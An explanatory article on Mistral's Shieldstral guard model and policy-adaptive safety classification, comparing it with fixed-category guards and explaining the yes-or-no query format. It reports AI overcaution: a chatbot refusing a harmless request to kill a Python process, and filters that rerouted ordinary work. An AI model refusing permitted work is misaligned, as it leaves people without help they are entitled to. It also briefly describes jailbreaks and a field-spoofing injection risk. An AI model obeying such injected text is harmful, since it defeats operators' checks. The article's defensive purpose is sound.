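# Shieldstral: safety policies written as yes-or-no questions at run time

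## What Shieldstral is and what a guard model does

Shieldstral is a guard model, an AI model that checks the inputs or outputs of another AI system, or the content that users post, for unsafe material. It can check both text and images. Mistral, a French AI company, released it on 4 August 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it. According to Mistral's release announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), most guard models carry a fixed list of harm categories in their weights. Shieldstral has no built-in list, so the operator (the company or developer that deploys the guard) writes a policy, a rule about what content to flag, as a yes-or-no question. The model then answers that question for each piece of content.

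### Where a guard model sits

In a product such as a chatbot, the main model is the large language model that writes the replies. Its makers usually train it to decline dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get around that training with a specially worded prompt, called a jailbreak. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard model of the same name, cites Meta's advice that developers should put guardrails on everything that enters or leaves the main model.

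A guard model can check the user's prompt before the main model processes it, or the main model's response before the user sees it. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) put their own guard model between users and a chatbot, and the success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. But every request then passes through a second model, and the size, speed and cost of that model add up quickly, as The Decoder's news report on the release, *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, points out.

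Checking responses also raises a timing problem. Many chat products show text while the main model is still producing it, so a verdict on the finished response comes too late for what the user has already read. An operator can run the guard repeatedly as the text comes in, but that takes many extra runs of a separate model. *PGuard* (2026) raises this objection and proposes building the check into the main model instead.

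A guard model can also work without a main model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces another guard model, gives the examples of a video-gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out reviews that look fake. "Unsafe" in this field often means only "against the operator's policy", so it can cover posts like these that aren't dangerous in the ordinary sense.

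In all these positions, the guard supplies a verdict and the operator's software may then block the message, hold it for a human reviewer or just record it. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT uses a safety filter to route emotional requests to stricter models. OpenAI lets developers decide how to use its guard's conclusions, "if at all".

### The four tasks

Guard models do four main jobs, and a guard that is good at one may be poor at another.

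A guard model's first task is to judge whether a user's message asks for or contains something harmful. Its second is to judge the AI system's response. Inan and colleagues separated the two because users mostly ask for information and help while AI systems mostly provide them, so the same standard does not fit both. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, but the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

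Detecting refusals, responses in which the main model declines to help, is a separate task. Developers want to count refusals because a main model can fail by turning away a harmless request as well as by helping with a dangerous one. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. One chatbot explains how. Another replies that it cannot give instructions for acts of violence. Both responses are harmless, so a guard that checks only for harm would pass both and miss the second chatbot's unnecessary refusal.

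The last job, which guard models took on late, is judging images, alone or with text. *ProGuard* (2025), a paper on guards for images and text, traces the field from commercial services such as OpenAI Moderation and Perspective, through open text models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, to recent guards that also accept images. It finds that the categories and training data of these recent guards still lean towards text.

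Mistral's pages divide the work slightly differently. The announcement lists toxicity detection (finding abusive or hateful language) as a fourth text task, while the documentation entry, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), has a separate item for judging a prompt and its response as a pair. How the tasks are divided matters less for Shieldstral than for a guard with a separate output for each task, because Shieldstral receives every task as a question about some content.

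### Harm taxonomies, training and run time

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of harm categories. Inan and colleagues drew up one with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Because the category names alone leave much undecided, they added guidelines on what counts as inappropriate in each. For example, if a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not provide links to health resources is inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. Another company could reasonably disagree with some of these rules, and Inan and colleagues present their taxonomy as a sample because no single standard exists.

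A guard model can get its categories during training or at run time. During training, developers use labelled examples to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Run time (also called inference time) is any later moment when someone uses the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. Changing a definition of hate speech that was built into the parameters requires training the model again, whereas an operator who types the definition into the request can change it between one message and the next.

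A fixed-category guard model is trained to judge content by one harm taxonomy, which its makers chose before release. A policy-adaptive guard model is designed to judge content by whatever policy it receives at run time. Shieldstral is policy-adaptive. Its makers trained it on a great many safety examples to apply whatever question the operator chooses.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. Shieldstral needs only one pass because its whole answer is a single token, "yes" or "no". A short calculation then converts the relative likelihood the model assigns to the two words into a score from 0 to 1.

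### Precision, recall and F1

To test a guard model, researchers run it on content that people or other models have already labelled and count its mistakes. Suppose 100 of an operator's 1,000 messages break the policy, and the guard flags 120 messages.

| | Breaks the policy | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Guard flags it | 80 hits | 40 false alarms |
| Guard passes it | 20 misses | 860 correct passes |

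Precision is the share of flagged messages that really break the policy, here 80 out of 120, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of violating messages that the guard catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this case that comes to 72.7%. Researchers prefer the harmonic mean to an ordinary average because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A guard that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 55%, which is too high for a useless guard, while its F1 is about 18%. Plain accuracy is also misleading, because a guard that flagged nothing would classify 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly but have zero recall.

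F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, but operators seldom do. A children's site may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while on other services false alarms drive users away. The Decoder reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, sent eight to nine percent of tasks to a weaker model in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Some of that rerouting may have been justified, but one medical physicist called the system unusable because his work so often includes the word "nuclear".

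F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test. The same guard, which catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags about 4.4% of harmless messages, would score 400 hits, 100 misses and about 22 false alarms on a test with 500 messages of each kind. Its F1 would rise from 72.7% to about 87%, although the guard has not changed. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of violations than ordinary traffic does, so an operator should expect lower precision in use than a published score suggests.

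The labels are also open to dispute. For WildGuard's test set, Rao and colleagues had three people label each of 1,725 prompts and responses, and took the majority vote as the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labelers scored 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. A guard's F1 on such a test set therefore measures its agreement with the majority of a small panel, and a gap of about a point between two guards may mean very little.

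In the same paper, the researchers also tested Llama Guard 2, which judges only harm, on the refusal task. They counted a response as a refusal if the model judged it safe and as compliance if the model flagged it. Its F1 was 90.8% on harmful responses and 64.1% on refusals. On refusals, a simple search for typical refusal phrases scored higher, at 71.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-4, when asked directly whether a response was a refusal, reached 98.1%.

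### The release

Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026, following a preprint with a July serial number. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial and non-commercial use. Mistral's earlier moderation products were hosted services with fixed taxonomies, and Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* identifies Shieldstral as the company's first moderation model with open weights. The documentation still labels version 1.0 a public preview. Mistral reports that the model matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size.

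Mistral built Shieldstral by further training the smallest member of Ministral 3, a family of general-purpose models in three sizes. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company made the family. It took Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, removed the parts that contributed least, trained what was left to imitate the original, and repeated the process at smaller and smaller sizes. A vision encoder with 410 million parameters converts images into a form the language model can process. Its design follows that of Pixtral, an earlier Mistral model that takes images as input.

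Mistral calls Shieldstral a "3B" (3-billion-parameter) model, but its documentation gives 3.8 billion parameters because that figure includes the vision encoder. According to the page for the starting model, Mistral's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, the language model has 3.4 billion parameters and the vision encoder has 0.4 billion, so "3B" is the rounded size of the language model alone.

The memory figures also differ. The announcement mentions a single graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory, while Mistral's tutorial, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, says the model needs about 8 GB. Both are plausible, because 3.8 billion parameters take up 7.6 GB at two bytes each, the standard format for this model, and a 16 GB card leaves room for long inputs or several requests at once. Either way the hardware is modest, and the tutorial runs on a GPU that Google provides for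 free.

Mistral trained Shieldstral on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, according to its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. The design could in theory accept 256,000, but Mistral recommends staying within the trained range and warns that very long documents can make the verdicts less reliable. The card lists twelve languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Reliability varies among them because the training data covers some much better than others.

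Mistral describes Shieldstral as "self-hosted only", so operators cannot send content to the company and get a verdict back, as they could with its earlier moderation products. They have to run the model themselves or rent a machine that does, and the cloud company Baseten already offers it for deployment. Self-hosting appeals to some operators because private messages never have to leave their own systems, but they also have to maintain the guard and check that their questions catch what they intend.

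Mistral gives the example of material that suits a tool for cybersecurity researchers but could do harm on a mental health platform. A guard with fixed categories applies the same list of harms to both products unless someone retrains it. With Shieldstral, an operator can keep the same model and ask a different question for each product.

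## Guard models with fixed categories, and the case against them

Some guard models return a score or label for each harm category on a set list and take no policy as input. Others take the list in the prompt, where the operator can edit it, but their makers trained them on only one list. Mistral does not distinguish between the two when it argues against fixed categories, although its argument is much stronger against guards whose list can't be edited.

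### Guards with a fixed output

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. OpenAI took a small GPT-style language model and replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks called heads, each of which scores one category. Five heads cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover especially severe content: sexual material involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence.

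The only input is the text to judge, so an operator cannot use the input to add a ninth category. Adding one requires a new head and labelled examples to train it. OpenAI could do this itself, and the service had eleven categories by December 2023, when Inan and colleagues tested it, including separate ones for expressing an intent to self-harm and for giving instructions on how to do it.

WildGuard, released in 2024, has a shorter output of three judgements: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Rao and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 13 risk categories under four headings (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), but they used it to generate training examples, and the model's output never includes a category. An operator therefore can't choose to ignore misinformation flags, because the output doesn't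 distinguish them from the rest.

Mistral (2024) launched a moderation service with a classifier trained on nine categories. Six cover sexual material, hate, violence, self-harm, dangerous or criminal acts, and personal identifying information. The other three cover detailed or tailored advice on health, money or law, so a user who asks what dose of a medicine to take could trigger a flag. Mistral has since deprecated that version. Its replacement splits dangerous from criminal content and adds a category for jailbreaking, for a total of eleven.

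### Llama Guard and the list in the prompt

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, receives its categories in its input text. In the tiger example from Inan and colleagues, a request goes as follows:

1. The operator's software states which side of the conversation to check, the user's messages or the AI system's.
2. It lists the categories with a code for each, here O1 for violence and hate, O2 for sexual content and O3 for criminal planning. Under each category it describes what is and is not acceptable.
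3. It inserts the conversation, in which the chatbot suggests stealing the tiger.
4. It sets the format of the answer: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.
5. Llama Guard generates the answer. When the request is to check the user, the answer is "safe". When the request is to check the chatbot, it is "unsafe" followed by O3.

Getting both verdicts takes two requests. Operators who want more than a label can also use the probability of the first word as a score.

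Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for failures) labelled 13,997 prompts and their responses using the six-category taxonomy. The model learned the categories from about three quarters of these, and the rest were used for testing. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm.

Inan and colleagues also altered the training requests to teach the model to use the list of categories. In some requests, they deleted categories that the example did not violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the codes, so that O3 did not always mean criminal planning. An operator can therefore remove a category from the prompt and expect Llama Guard to stop flagging it. But no training example contained a seventh category,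 or a different definition of one of the six.

To see what happens with a different list of categories, the researchers used 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled by its own taxonomy. A guard that returns scores flags more or less content depending on its threshold, the score above which the operator's software flags something. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect guard.

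| Guard and prompt | AUPRC on OpenAI's dataset |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own six categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and 2 to 4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own classifier | 0.856 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Inan and colleagues' conclusion that adapting the model through the prompt alone is effective. Swapping the list raised the score by only 0.010. A model that did not use the new list would still have reached 0.837, because the two taxonomies overlap considerably and the test counted only "safe" against "unsafe". Performance was lower when the researchers scored each category separately. Llama Guard's taxonomy, for example, has no separate guidance on harassment or graphic violence and does not divide hate from violence as OpenAI's does. The examples in the prompt helped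 more than the new list did, but they also concerned familiar kinds of harm. These results don't show whether Llama Guard could learn from a prompt to find cheating in a video game.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, are more critical of a later Llama Guard with 14 categories. In their comparison of guards, they write that operators can exempt a category but must retrain the model to make any change to the taxonomy's structure.

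### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to make a fixed taxonomy more flexible by adding a third verdict. Its guard, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), has nine categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personally identifiable information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for user prompts only, jailbreaks. The main version of the model receives these categories in its prompt, as Llama Guard does, and classifies content as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The third verdict is for content whose safety depends on the context or could reasonably be judged differently in different applications.

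Few training examples came with a "controversial" label, so the team had to create more. It had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the model pass borderline content that it had previously flagged. The team therefore split its data in half and trained strict and loose models on one half by varying the share of safe examples. It ran these models on the other half and labeled the examples they disagreed on as controversial. Then it swapped the halves and repeated the process.

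An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) and switch between the two without retraining the model. Because the model also outputs a category, the operator's software could in principle apply strict mode to violence and loose mode to sexual content.

However, because of how the team made it, the label marks only content near the boundary of one set of labels, where a slightly stricter or looser model would change its verdict. Two operators can also disagree about content far from that boundary. For example, working code for breaking into a computer is plainly unsafe by most general taxonomies but routine material on a platform for professional security testers.

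*Shieldstral*, Mistral's technical paper on the model (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), classes Qwen3Guard and the current Llama Guard as non-adaptive, even though both have categories in the prompt. The line between adaptive and non-adaptive guards is not sharp. *Shieldstral* counts Google's ShieldGemma as adaptive, while *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the fixed-taxonomy guards.

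### Mistral's argument

Mistral's announcement and the paper by Calvi and colleagues make the same case against fixed categories, which comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public safety datasets divide harm in different ways, so there is no single correct set of categories for a guard to learn.
2. Different products need different rules about what to flag.
3. A guard with fixed categories gives the same content the same label in every product.
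4. Therefore, moving such a guard to a new setting means retraining it.

Conflicting labels across datasets are mostly a problem for whoever trains the guard, because they make the data hard to combine. The rest of the argument concerns the operator and would hold even if every public dataset used the same taxonomy.

### How far datasets disagree

There is good evidence that datasets disagree. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, a tool for finding abusive comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. On hateful content in OpenAI's own test data, OpenAI's classifier had an AUPRC of 0.797 and Perspective 0.691. On toxic comments in Jigsaw's data, Perspective scored higher, at 0.977 to 0.930. Some of these comparisons are approximate because OpenAI's taxonomy has no "toxic" category, which is itself an example of the disagreement between datasets.

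The Qwen team's two modes are a cleaner test because they use the same model and differ only in how they treat controversial content. On prompts from Aegis, a safety dataset from Nvidia, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode. On OpenAI's dataset, loose mode did better, with 80.7% against 68.3% in strict mode. The team found less disagreement over responses than over prompts. It suspects that some dataset makers allow a borderline prompt because they expect the main model to answer it safely, while others prefer to block it before it reaches the model.

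The disagreement seems to be more about how strict to be than about which topics count as harmful. Rao and colleagues found that published taxonomies overlap significantly. To generate some of Shieldstral's training data, Calvi and colleagues merged 11 existing taxonomies into one tree with 73 categories at its finest level. A long enough list can evidently cover most of the topics, but it cannot settle how strict to be within each one. Inan and colleagues point out that two policies with identical categories could still set different thresholds.

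No taxonomy of harm is uniquely correct, but a company can still choose one and train a model to apply it well. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set, which were labelled using its own taxonomy, and scored lower on data that followed other definitions of harm.

### Different rules for different products

Piao and colleagues tested how much the choice of policy changes safety labels by having people label the same 62 image pairs under five policies. Each pair consisted of an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the offending part. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the most restrictive. This range is wider than an operator is likely to see, because the researchers made the extreme policies deliberately counterintuitive. The strictest, for example, forbids any picture of a kiss. They describe only the third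 and fourth policies as close to mainstream norms.

Fixed categories can also be a poor fit for ordinary products. Mistral's category for tailored medical advice makes sense for a bank's chatbot but would stop a medical advice service from doing its job. Zhang and colleagues mention a short-video platform that wants its own policy on youth safety. Markov and colleagues, who built a fixed taxonomy, concede that a sentence such as "I will kill you" counts as violence under their rules but may be unobjectionable in fiction.

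### The same label in every setting

In the fiction example, a guard can take the surrounding story into account if it appears in the text with the threat. Mistral's 2024 service could judge the last message of a conversation in light of the earlier ones because, the company said, undesirable content is "very specific to a given context". The company meant the context of the conversation. The input didn't specify whether the classifier was working for a bank or a publisher of crime novels.

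Calvi and colleagues write that most existing guards "produce identical labels regardless of who is asking or why". This largely describes how guards with a fixed output work. WildGuard, for example, receives a prompt and perhaps a response, and gives the same verdict whenever those are the same. Llama Guard is an exception, because two operators who send it the same conversation with different category lists can get different answers. Its training included examples whose label changed from unsafe to safe solely because a category had been removed from the list.

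The operator's software decides what to do with each label, so identical labels can lead to different treatment. This weakens the argument that identical labels make retraining necessary.

### What an operator can change without retraining

Operators of Mistral's hosted moderation service can adjust how strictly it applies each category by setting a separate threshold between 0 and 1, according to *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the documentation for the current eleven-category version. In one of its examples, the thresholds for sexual content and self-harm are both 0.1, so a message that scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm is blocked because of the sexual content alone. A children's site could choose thresholds that low, and a site for adult fiction could set a much higher one for sexual content.

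A threshold of 1 switches a category off, and another setting ignores every category that the operator has not listed. Mistral's tutorial for the older service checks only five of the nine categories. So the medical service in the earlier example can turn off the health category and keep the other ten without retraining anything. The only recurring task is recalibration, which Mistral warns may be necessary for operators who rely on the scores, since updates to the underlying model may shift them.

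The controls differ from guard to guard:

| Guard | What the operator can change at run time | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | Thresholds; which categories to act on | New categories and new definitions |
| WildGuard | Which of the three judgements to act on | Any choice between kinds of harm |
| Mistral's hosted service | Thresholds; which categories to act on | New categories and new definitions |
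| Llama Guard | Which categories to list; their wording, with less certain results | Dependable judgements on categories unlike those in training |
| Qwen3Guard | Whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe | A boundary drawn by the operator |

None of these settings can divide a category. Suppose the operator of a cybersecurity tool wants to allow questions about malware but block questions about selling drugs. In Mistral's service, both may fall under "criminal", which covers content that describes or promotes illegal activities. The same threshold then applies to both, so raising it to let more malware questions through also lets through more questions about selling drugs. Changing a threshold also can't add a category that the model does not score, such as cheating in a game. When Mistral separated dangerous from criminal content, it did so in a new model, and operators had to move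 their settings to it.

Mistral's conclusion, as the announcement words it, is therefore too broad. Some new settings need only a different threshold or a shorter list of categories. An operator must retrain a guard with a fixed output to add or redraw a category, and may have to retrain Llama Guard if the new category is very different from the old ones. Piao and colleagues found that image guards trained under a single policy did well on that policy but much worse on policies not used in training, which suggests that editing the prompt will not always be enough.

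The burden of retraining depends mostly on the labelled examples, since the computation can be modest. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard in 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs. They then trained it further on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. With a fifth of the training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model of the same size trained on all the data, so an existing guard is a good starting point for a new taxonomy.

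Finding examples is harder. Markov and colleagues saw hateful threats in only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled, so labellers would have to read nearly six million random prompts to collect a thousand. The researchers instead used their current classifier to pick out likely candidates, which raised the share of such threats among the examples sent for labelling from 0.03% to 0.67%. For categories with no examples, they had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write some. A large company can do this work once for a taxonomy that it will use for years, but an operator with several products and rules that change every few months would have to keep repeating it.

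A guard that accepts written policies avoids that work only if it applies them correctly. Zhang and colleagues gave ten leading general-purpose models conversations with policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts. These figures do not carry over to Shieldstral, because getting a whole set right is much harder than answering one yes-or-no question. They do show that writing a policy into a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

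### Where a shared list helps

Fixed categories also have advantages that Mistral's argument leaves out. One is that they give researchers a shared definition of a correct answer, which they need to compare guards. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 18 guard models on the same prompts and responses, labelled according to nine risk categories. On prompts, F1 ranged from 39.9% for the original Llama Guard to 91.2% for the larger version of PolyGuard, a multilingual guard. Researchers could not make this comparison if each operator tested a guard on its own private policy.

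Such a ranking still reflects both how well a guard classifies and how closely its taxonomy matches the test's. Each maker trained its guard on its own taxonomy, so a guard loses points wherever its definitions differ from the test's. Rao and colleagues warn of this problem with WildGuard's test set. A common test would be fairest if every maker had trained its guard on the test's taxonomy.

A shared list also suits harms that almost every operator must block, such as sexual content involving minors. No product needs its own version of that rule, and relying on each operator to remember it and word it well would be dangerous. A guard with a fixed output checks its whole list every time, whereas Shieldstral answers only the question in the request. Mistral still offers its eleven-category service, so an operator can run a fixed list on all its traffic and use Shieldstral for rules the list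 doesn't cover.

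## A policy written as a yes-or-no question

A Shieldstral request has two messages. The first is a fixed system message that tells the model to judge whether "the Document meets the requirements", given a query and an instruction, and to answer only "yes" or "no". The second has three labelled fields. The operator's policy goes in the instruction and query fields, and the content to judge goes in the document field.

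The first example in Mistral's tutorial fills the fields like this:

| Field | Contents in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model is a strict safety moderator and should have a low tolerance | The setting and the strictness |
| Query | "Does this content promote physical violence?" | The rule to apply |
| Document | A user asks how to hurt someone without being caught | The content to judge |

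The resulting safety score is 0.986, close to a certain "yes". If the user asks about exercises for core strength instead, the score is 0.003.

The instruction can also define what counts as unsafe or list the categories to watch for. Mistral recommends keeping it constant throughout a product and changing only the query. In *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, Eisele (2026) built a small demonstration service with one policy for public customer support and another for a company's security researchers. The researchers' instruction describes authorised engineers in a controlled lab, and the query asks only whether the request is unsafe for their assistant. One sample document asks for a plan to simulate credential stuffing, an attack that tries stolen passwords on many accounts, in an isolated training lab. Here the instruction contains nearly the whole policy, and the model has to work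 out what would be unsafe in such a lab.

The query must be a single yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text describe deliberate physical harm?" Mistral warns against using a statement, a keyword or an abstract label, which rules out "violence" as a query.

The document can be a prompt, a response, the two together, or an image with or without text. Operators can mark the speakers in any consistent way. For a long conversation, Mistral's tutorial suggests that checking only the last user message and any response to it is usually enough, although the model then can't take earlier messages into account. The document is also the only field the operator doesn't write, and Mistral's sample code inserts it unaltered, so a user could type a fake query label into a message and follow it with their own question. It is unclear how often this would change a verdict, but the operator's software can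 remove such labels before the check.

### A format that probably comes from search

This format closely matches one that the Qwen team published in 2025 for Qwen3-Reranker, a family of models that rank search results. According to Qwen's page for the 8-billion-parameter version, the reranker's system message differs from Shieldstral's by only one word, with "Instruct" where Mistral has "Instruction". The three field labels are the same, in the same order, and both models get their score by comparing "yes" with "no". *Shieldstral* does not cite the reranker, so its influence is an inference, but two teams are unlikely to have written nearly identical two-sentence messages by chance.

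Search engines often work in two stages. A fast method picks perhaps a hundred candidates from the whole collection. The reranker then processes each candidate together with the query and sorts the candidates by score. In one of Qwen's examples, the query is about the capital of China, and the candidates are a sentence about Beijing and a short passage about gravity. The reranker scores them 5.06 and −14.25, where a positive number favours "yes". The instruction specifies what kind of match is wanted, and the default is passages that answer a web search query.

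Judging a violation has the same form as judging relevance, because in both cases the model decides whether a document fits a description supplied at run time. If the query asks whether the content promotes physical violence, the documents that fit are the ones to flag. This explains the odd wording of Shieldstral's system message, under which a violent threat "meets the requirements". The form also suits policies because rerankers have to handle new queries, since nobody can train a separate one for every search, just as a policy-adaptive guard has to handle new rules.

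Unlike a reranker, which only needs to put the best documents first, a guard needs a cut-off between what to flag and what to pass. A relevant document also isn't necessarily a violation. A newspaper report on a racist attack is highly relevant to a search for racist violence, but it doesn't promote such violence. An operator therefore has to choose the verb in the question carefully, because asking whether a document "promotes", "describes" or "mentions" racist violence would flag different documents.

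Qwen advises developers to write the reranker's instructions in English, even for documents in other languages, because most of its training instructions were in English. The same advice probably applies to Shieldstral, because when Mistral generated synthetic training examples, it asked for the text in its original language but the questions in English.

### One message, three questions

Mistral's tutorial applies three questions to the same message, which calls someone an idiot and promises they will get "what's coming". Each question comes with the same instruction to moderate strictly.

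| Query | Score | Flagged at the default threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Does this content contain hate speech targeting a protected group?" | 0.007 | No |
| "Does this content constitute harassment or personal attacks?" | 0.998 | Yes |
| "Does this content contain threats of violence or harm?" | 0.798 | Yes |

The message is hostile, so a model that only detected hostility would give all three questions high scores. Shieldstral gives hate speech a very low score, and the message contains nothing about anyone's race, religion or other group. The insult clearly counts as harassment. The threat is less explicit because the sender never says what will happen, which fits its lower score of 0.798.

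Each score comes from a separate request, so the three do not have to add up to 1, and a message can break several rules or none. The operator can also handle each kind of violation differently, for example by hiding messages that harass and sending threats to a human reviewer. The example is weak evidence of accuracy because it is only one message and Mistral chose it.

### Rules outside the usual harm lists

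The tutorial also includes rules that have less to do with danger. On a question about specific investment advice, written for a regulated financial platform, a chatbot's suggestion to put all one's savings into Bitcoin scores 0.972. A message containing a social security number and a home address scores 0.995 on a question about personal information, and the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19 scores 0.991 on one about unverified medical claims.

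These examples are less new than they look, because Mistral's 2024 moderation service already had fixed categories covering personal information and tailored advice on money and health. All three documents are also blatant violations. A harder test of the financial rule would include a chatbot explaining what an index fund is, or saying that many people in their thirties hold mostly shares, because the operator needs to know where general information becomes advice.

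The request format also accepts rules less like those on the usual lists, such as a ban on posts about cheating in a game, but the tutorial has no example of one.

### One question per rule or one for the whole list

An operator with several rules can ask about each one separately or put them all into one request. In Mistral's example of a combined request, the instruction lists hate speech, harassment, threats of violence, sexually explicit content and promotion of illegal activities, and the query is whether the content is unsafe according to any of them. The example message, about weekend hiking, scores 0.002.

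Checking 1,000 messages this way takes 1,000 calls to the model, while asking about the five categories separately takes 5,000. An independent developer who converted Mistral's model for Apple computers measured 0.12 seconds per verdict on an M4 Max chip with short inputs and 0.23 seconds with longer ones. At those speeds, five questions in a row would take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, though a server can process several requests at once.

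The combined request saves time but gives less information. A high score means the content probably falls under at least one of the five categories, but it doesn't show which. The operator therefore cannot tell the user which rule they broke, set a stricter threshold for threats than for insults, or find out which category is causing false alarms. In its model card, Mistral recommends the broad question only for an overall safe-or-unsafe decision, and separate queries for separate policies.

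Asking separate questions also increases false flags. If each of five questions wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and the mistakes are independent, about 9.6% of harmless messages will trigger at least one flag, since 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096. In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the combined rate would be lower, but it would still grow as the operator added rules.

Some operators may prefer to ask the broad question first and the specific ones only about the messages it flags. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 messages, the two stages would take 1,250 calls. But any message that the broad question missed would never be checked against the specific ones.

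The best evidence on splitting a policy into separate rules comes from tests of other models. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, another guard that accepts written policies, either the whole policy at once or one rule at a time. They then scored how closely its list of broken rules matched the correct one. The average score rose from 23.6% with the whole policy to 52.4% with one rule at a time. For GPT-5.5, a much stronger general-purpose model, it rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%.

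Most of the guard's improvement came on policies whose rules depended on one another. Its score rose from 12.1% to 64.7% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions, but only from 56.8% to 65.3% when the rules were independent. In the one-rule tests, however, the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy that bore on each rule, so the guard did not have to find them. *LPG* (2026), a paper on faster policy-reading guards, describes finding the relevant clauses of a long policy as a burden on these guards. With Shieldstral's one-question format, the operator does much of that work when writing the question.

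### Questions that are hard to word

An operator can write exceptions into the instruction. The developer of the Apple version gives the example of an instruction to flag the promotion of self-harm but not requests for help or support resources. In the developer's tests, a message seeking help scored 0.0001. A refusal to reveal someone's private details scored 0.0003, while a request for such details scored 1.0000. These results are encouraging for messages that share a topic with a violation, but the developer published only nine cases and did not repeat the help-seeking case without the exception. The model might have passed that message anyway, because asking for help does not promote self-harm.

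Exceptions caused many of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found in general-purpose models. The models often relied on one phrase that resembled the condition for an exception and missed other parts of the conversation showing that the exception did not apply. With Shieldstral, an operator could avoid writing an exception by asking two questions, one about promoting self-harm and one about seeking help, and using ordinary software to combine the answers. The operator would then have to decide how to handle a message that does both.

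Mistral recommends one policy per query, but some of its own examples join two with "or". One asks whether medical content makes unverified claims or recommends treatments without evidence. This is logically harmless, since the answer should be "yes" if either part is true. But as with a broad question over a list, the operator does not learn which part was true. If the two parts call for different responses, they need separate queries.

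In one of the tutorial's examples, a user of a children's educational platform asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The query is whether the result could contain language or themes "inappropriate for children under 10", and the score is 0.531, just above the default threshold. That phrase is vague, and reasonable parents would disagree about whether it applies to this story, so a score near the middle is understandable. The query is also missing a verb, and the word "could" makes the answer yes for a great many prompts. Any of these faults might have moved the score.

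If an operator doesn't define "inappropriate", the model's answer depends on whatever it learned in training. Asking whether the story would describe injury or death is more definite, and the instruction has room for a longer definition. Writing the definition forces the operator to choose a rule, and some of the choices will be uncomfortable. For example, a ban on any mention of death would exclude many fairy tales.

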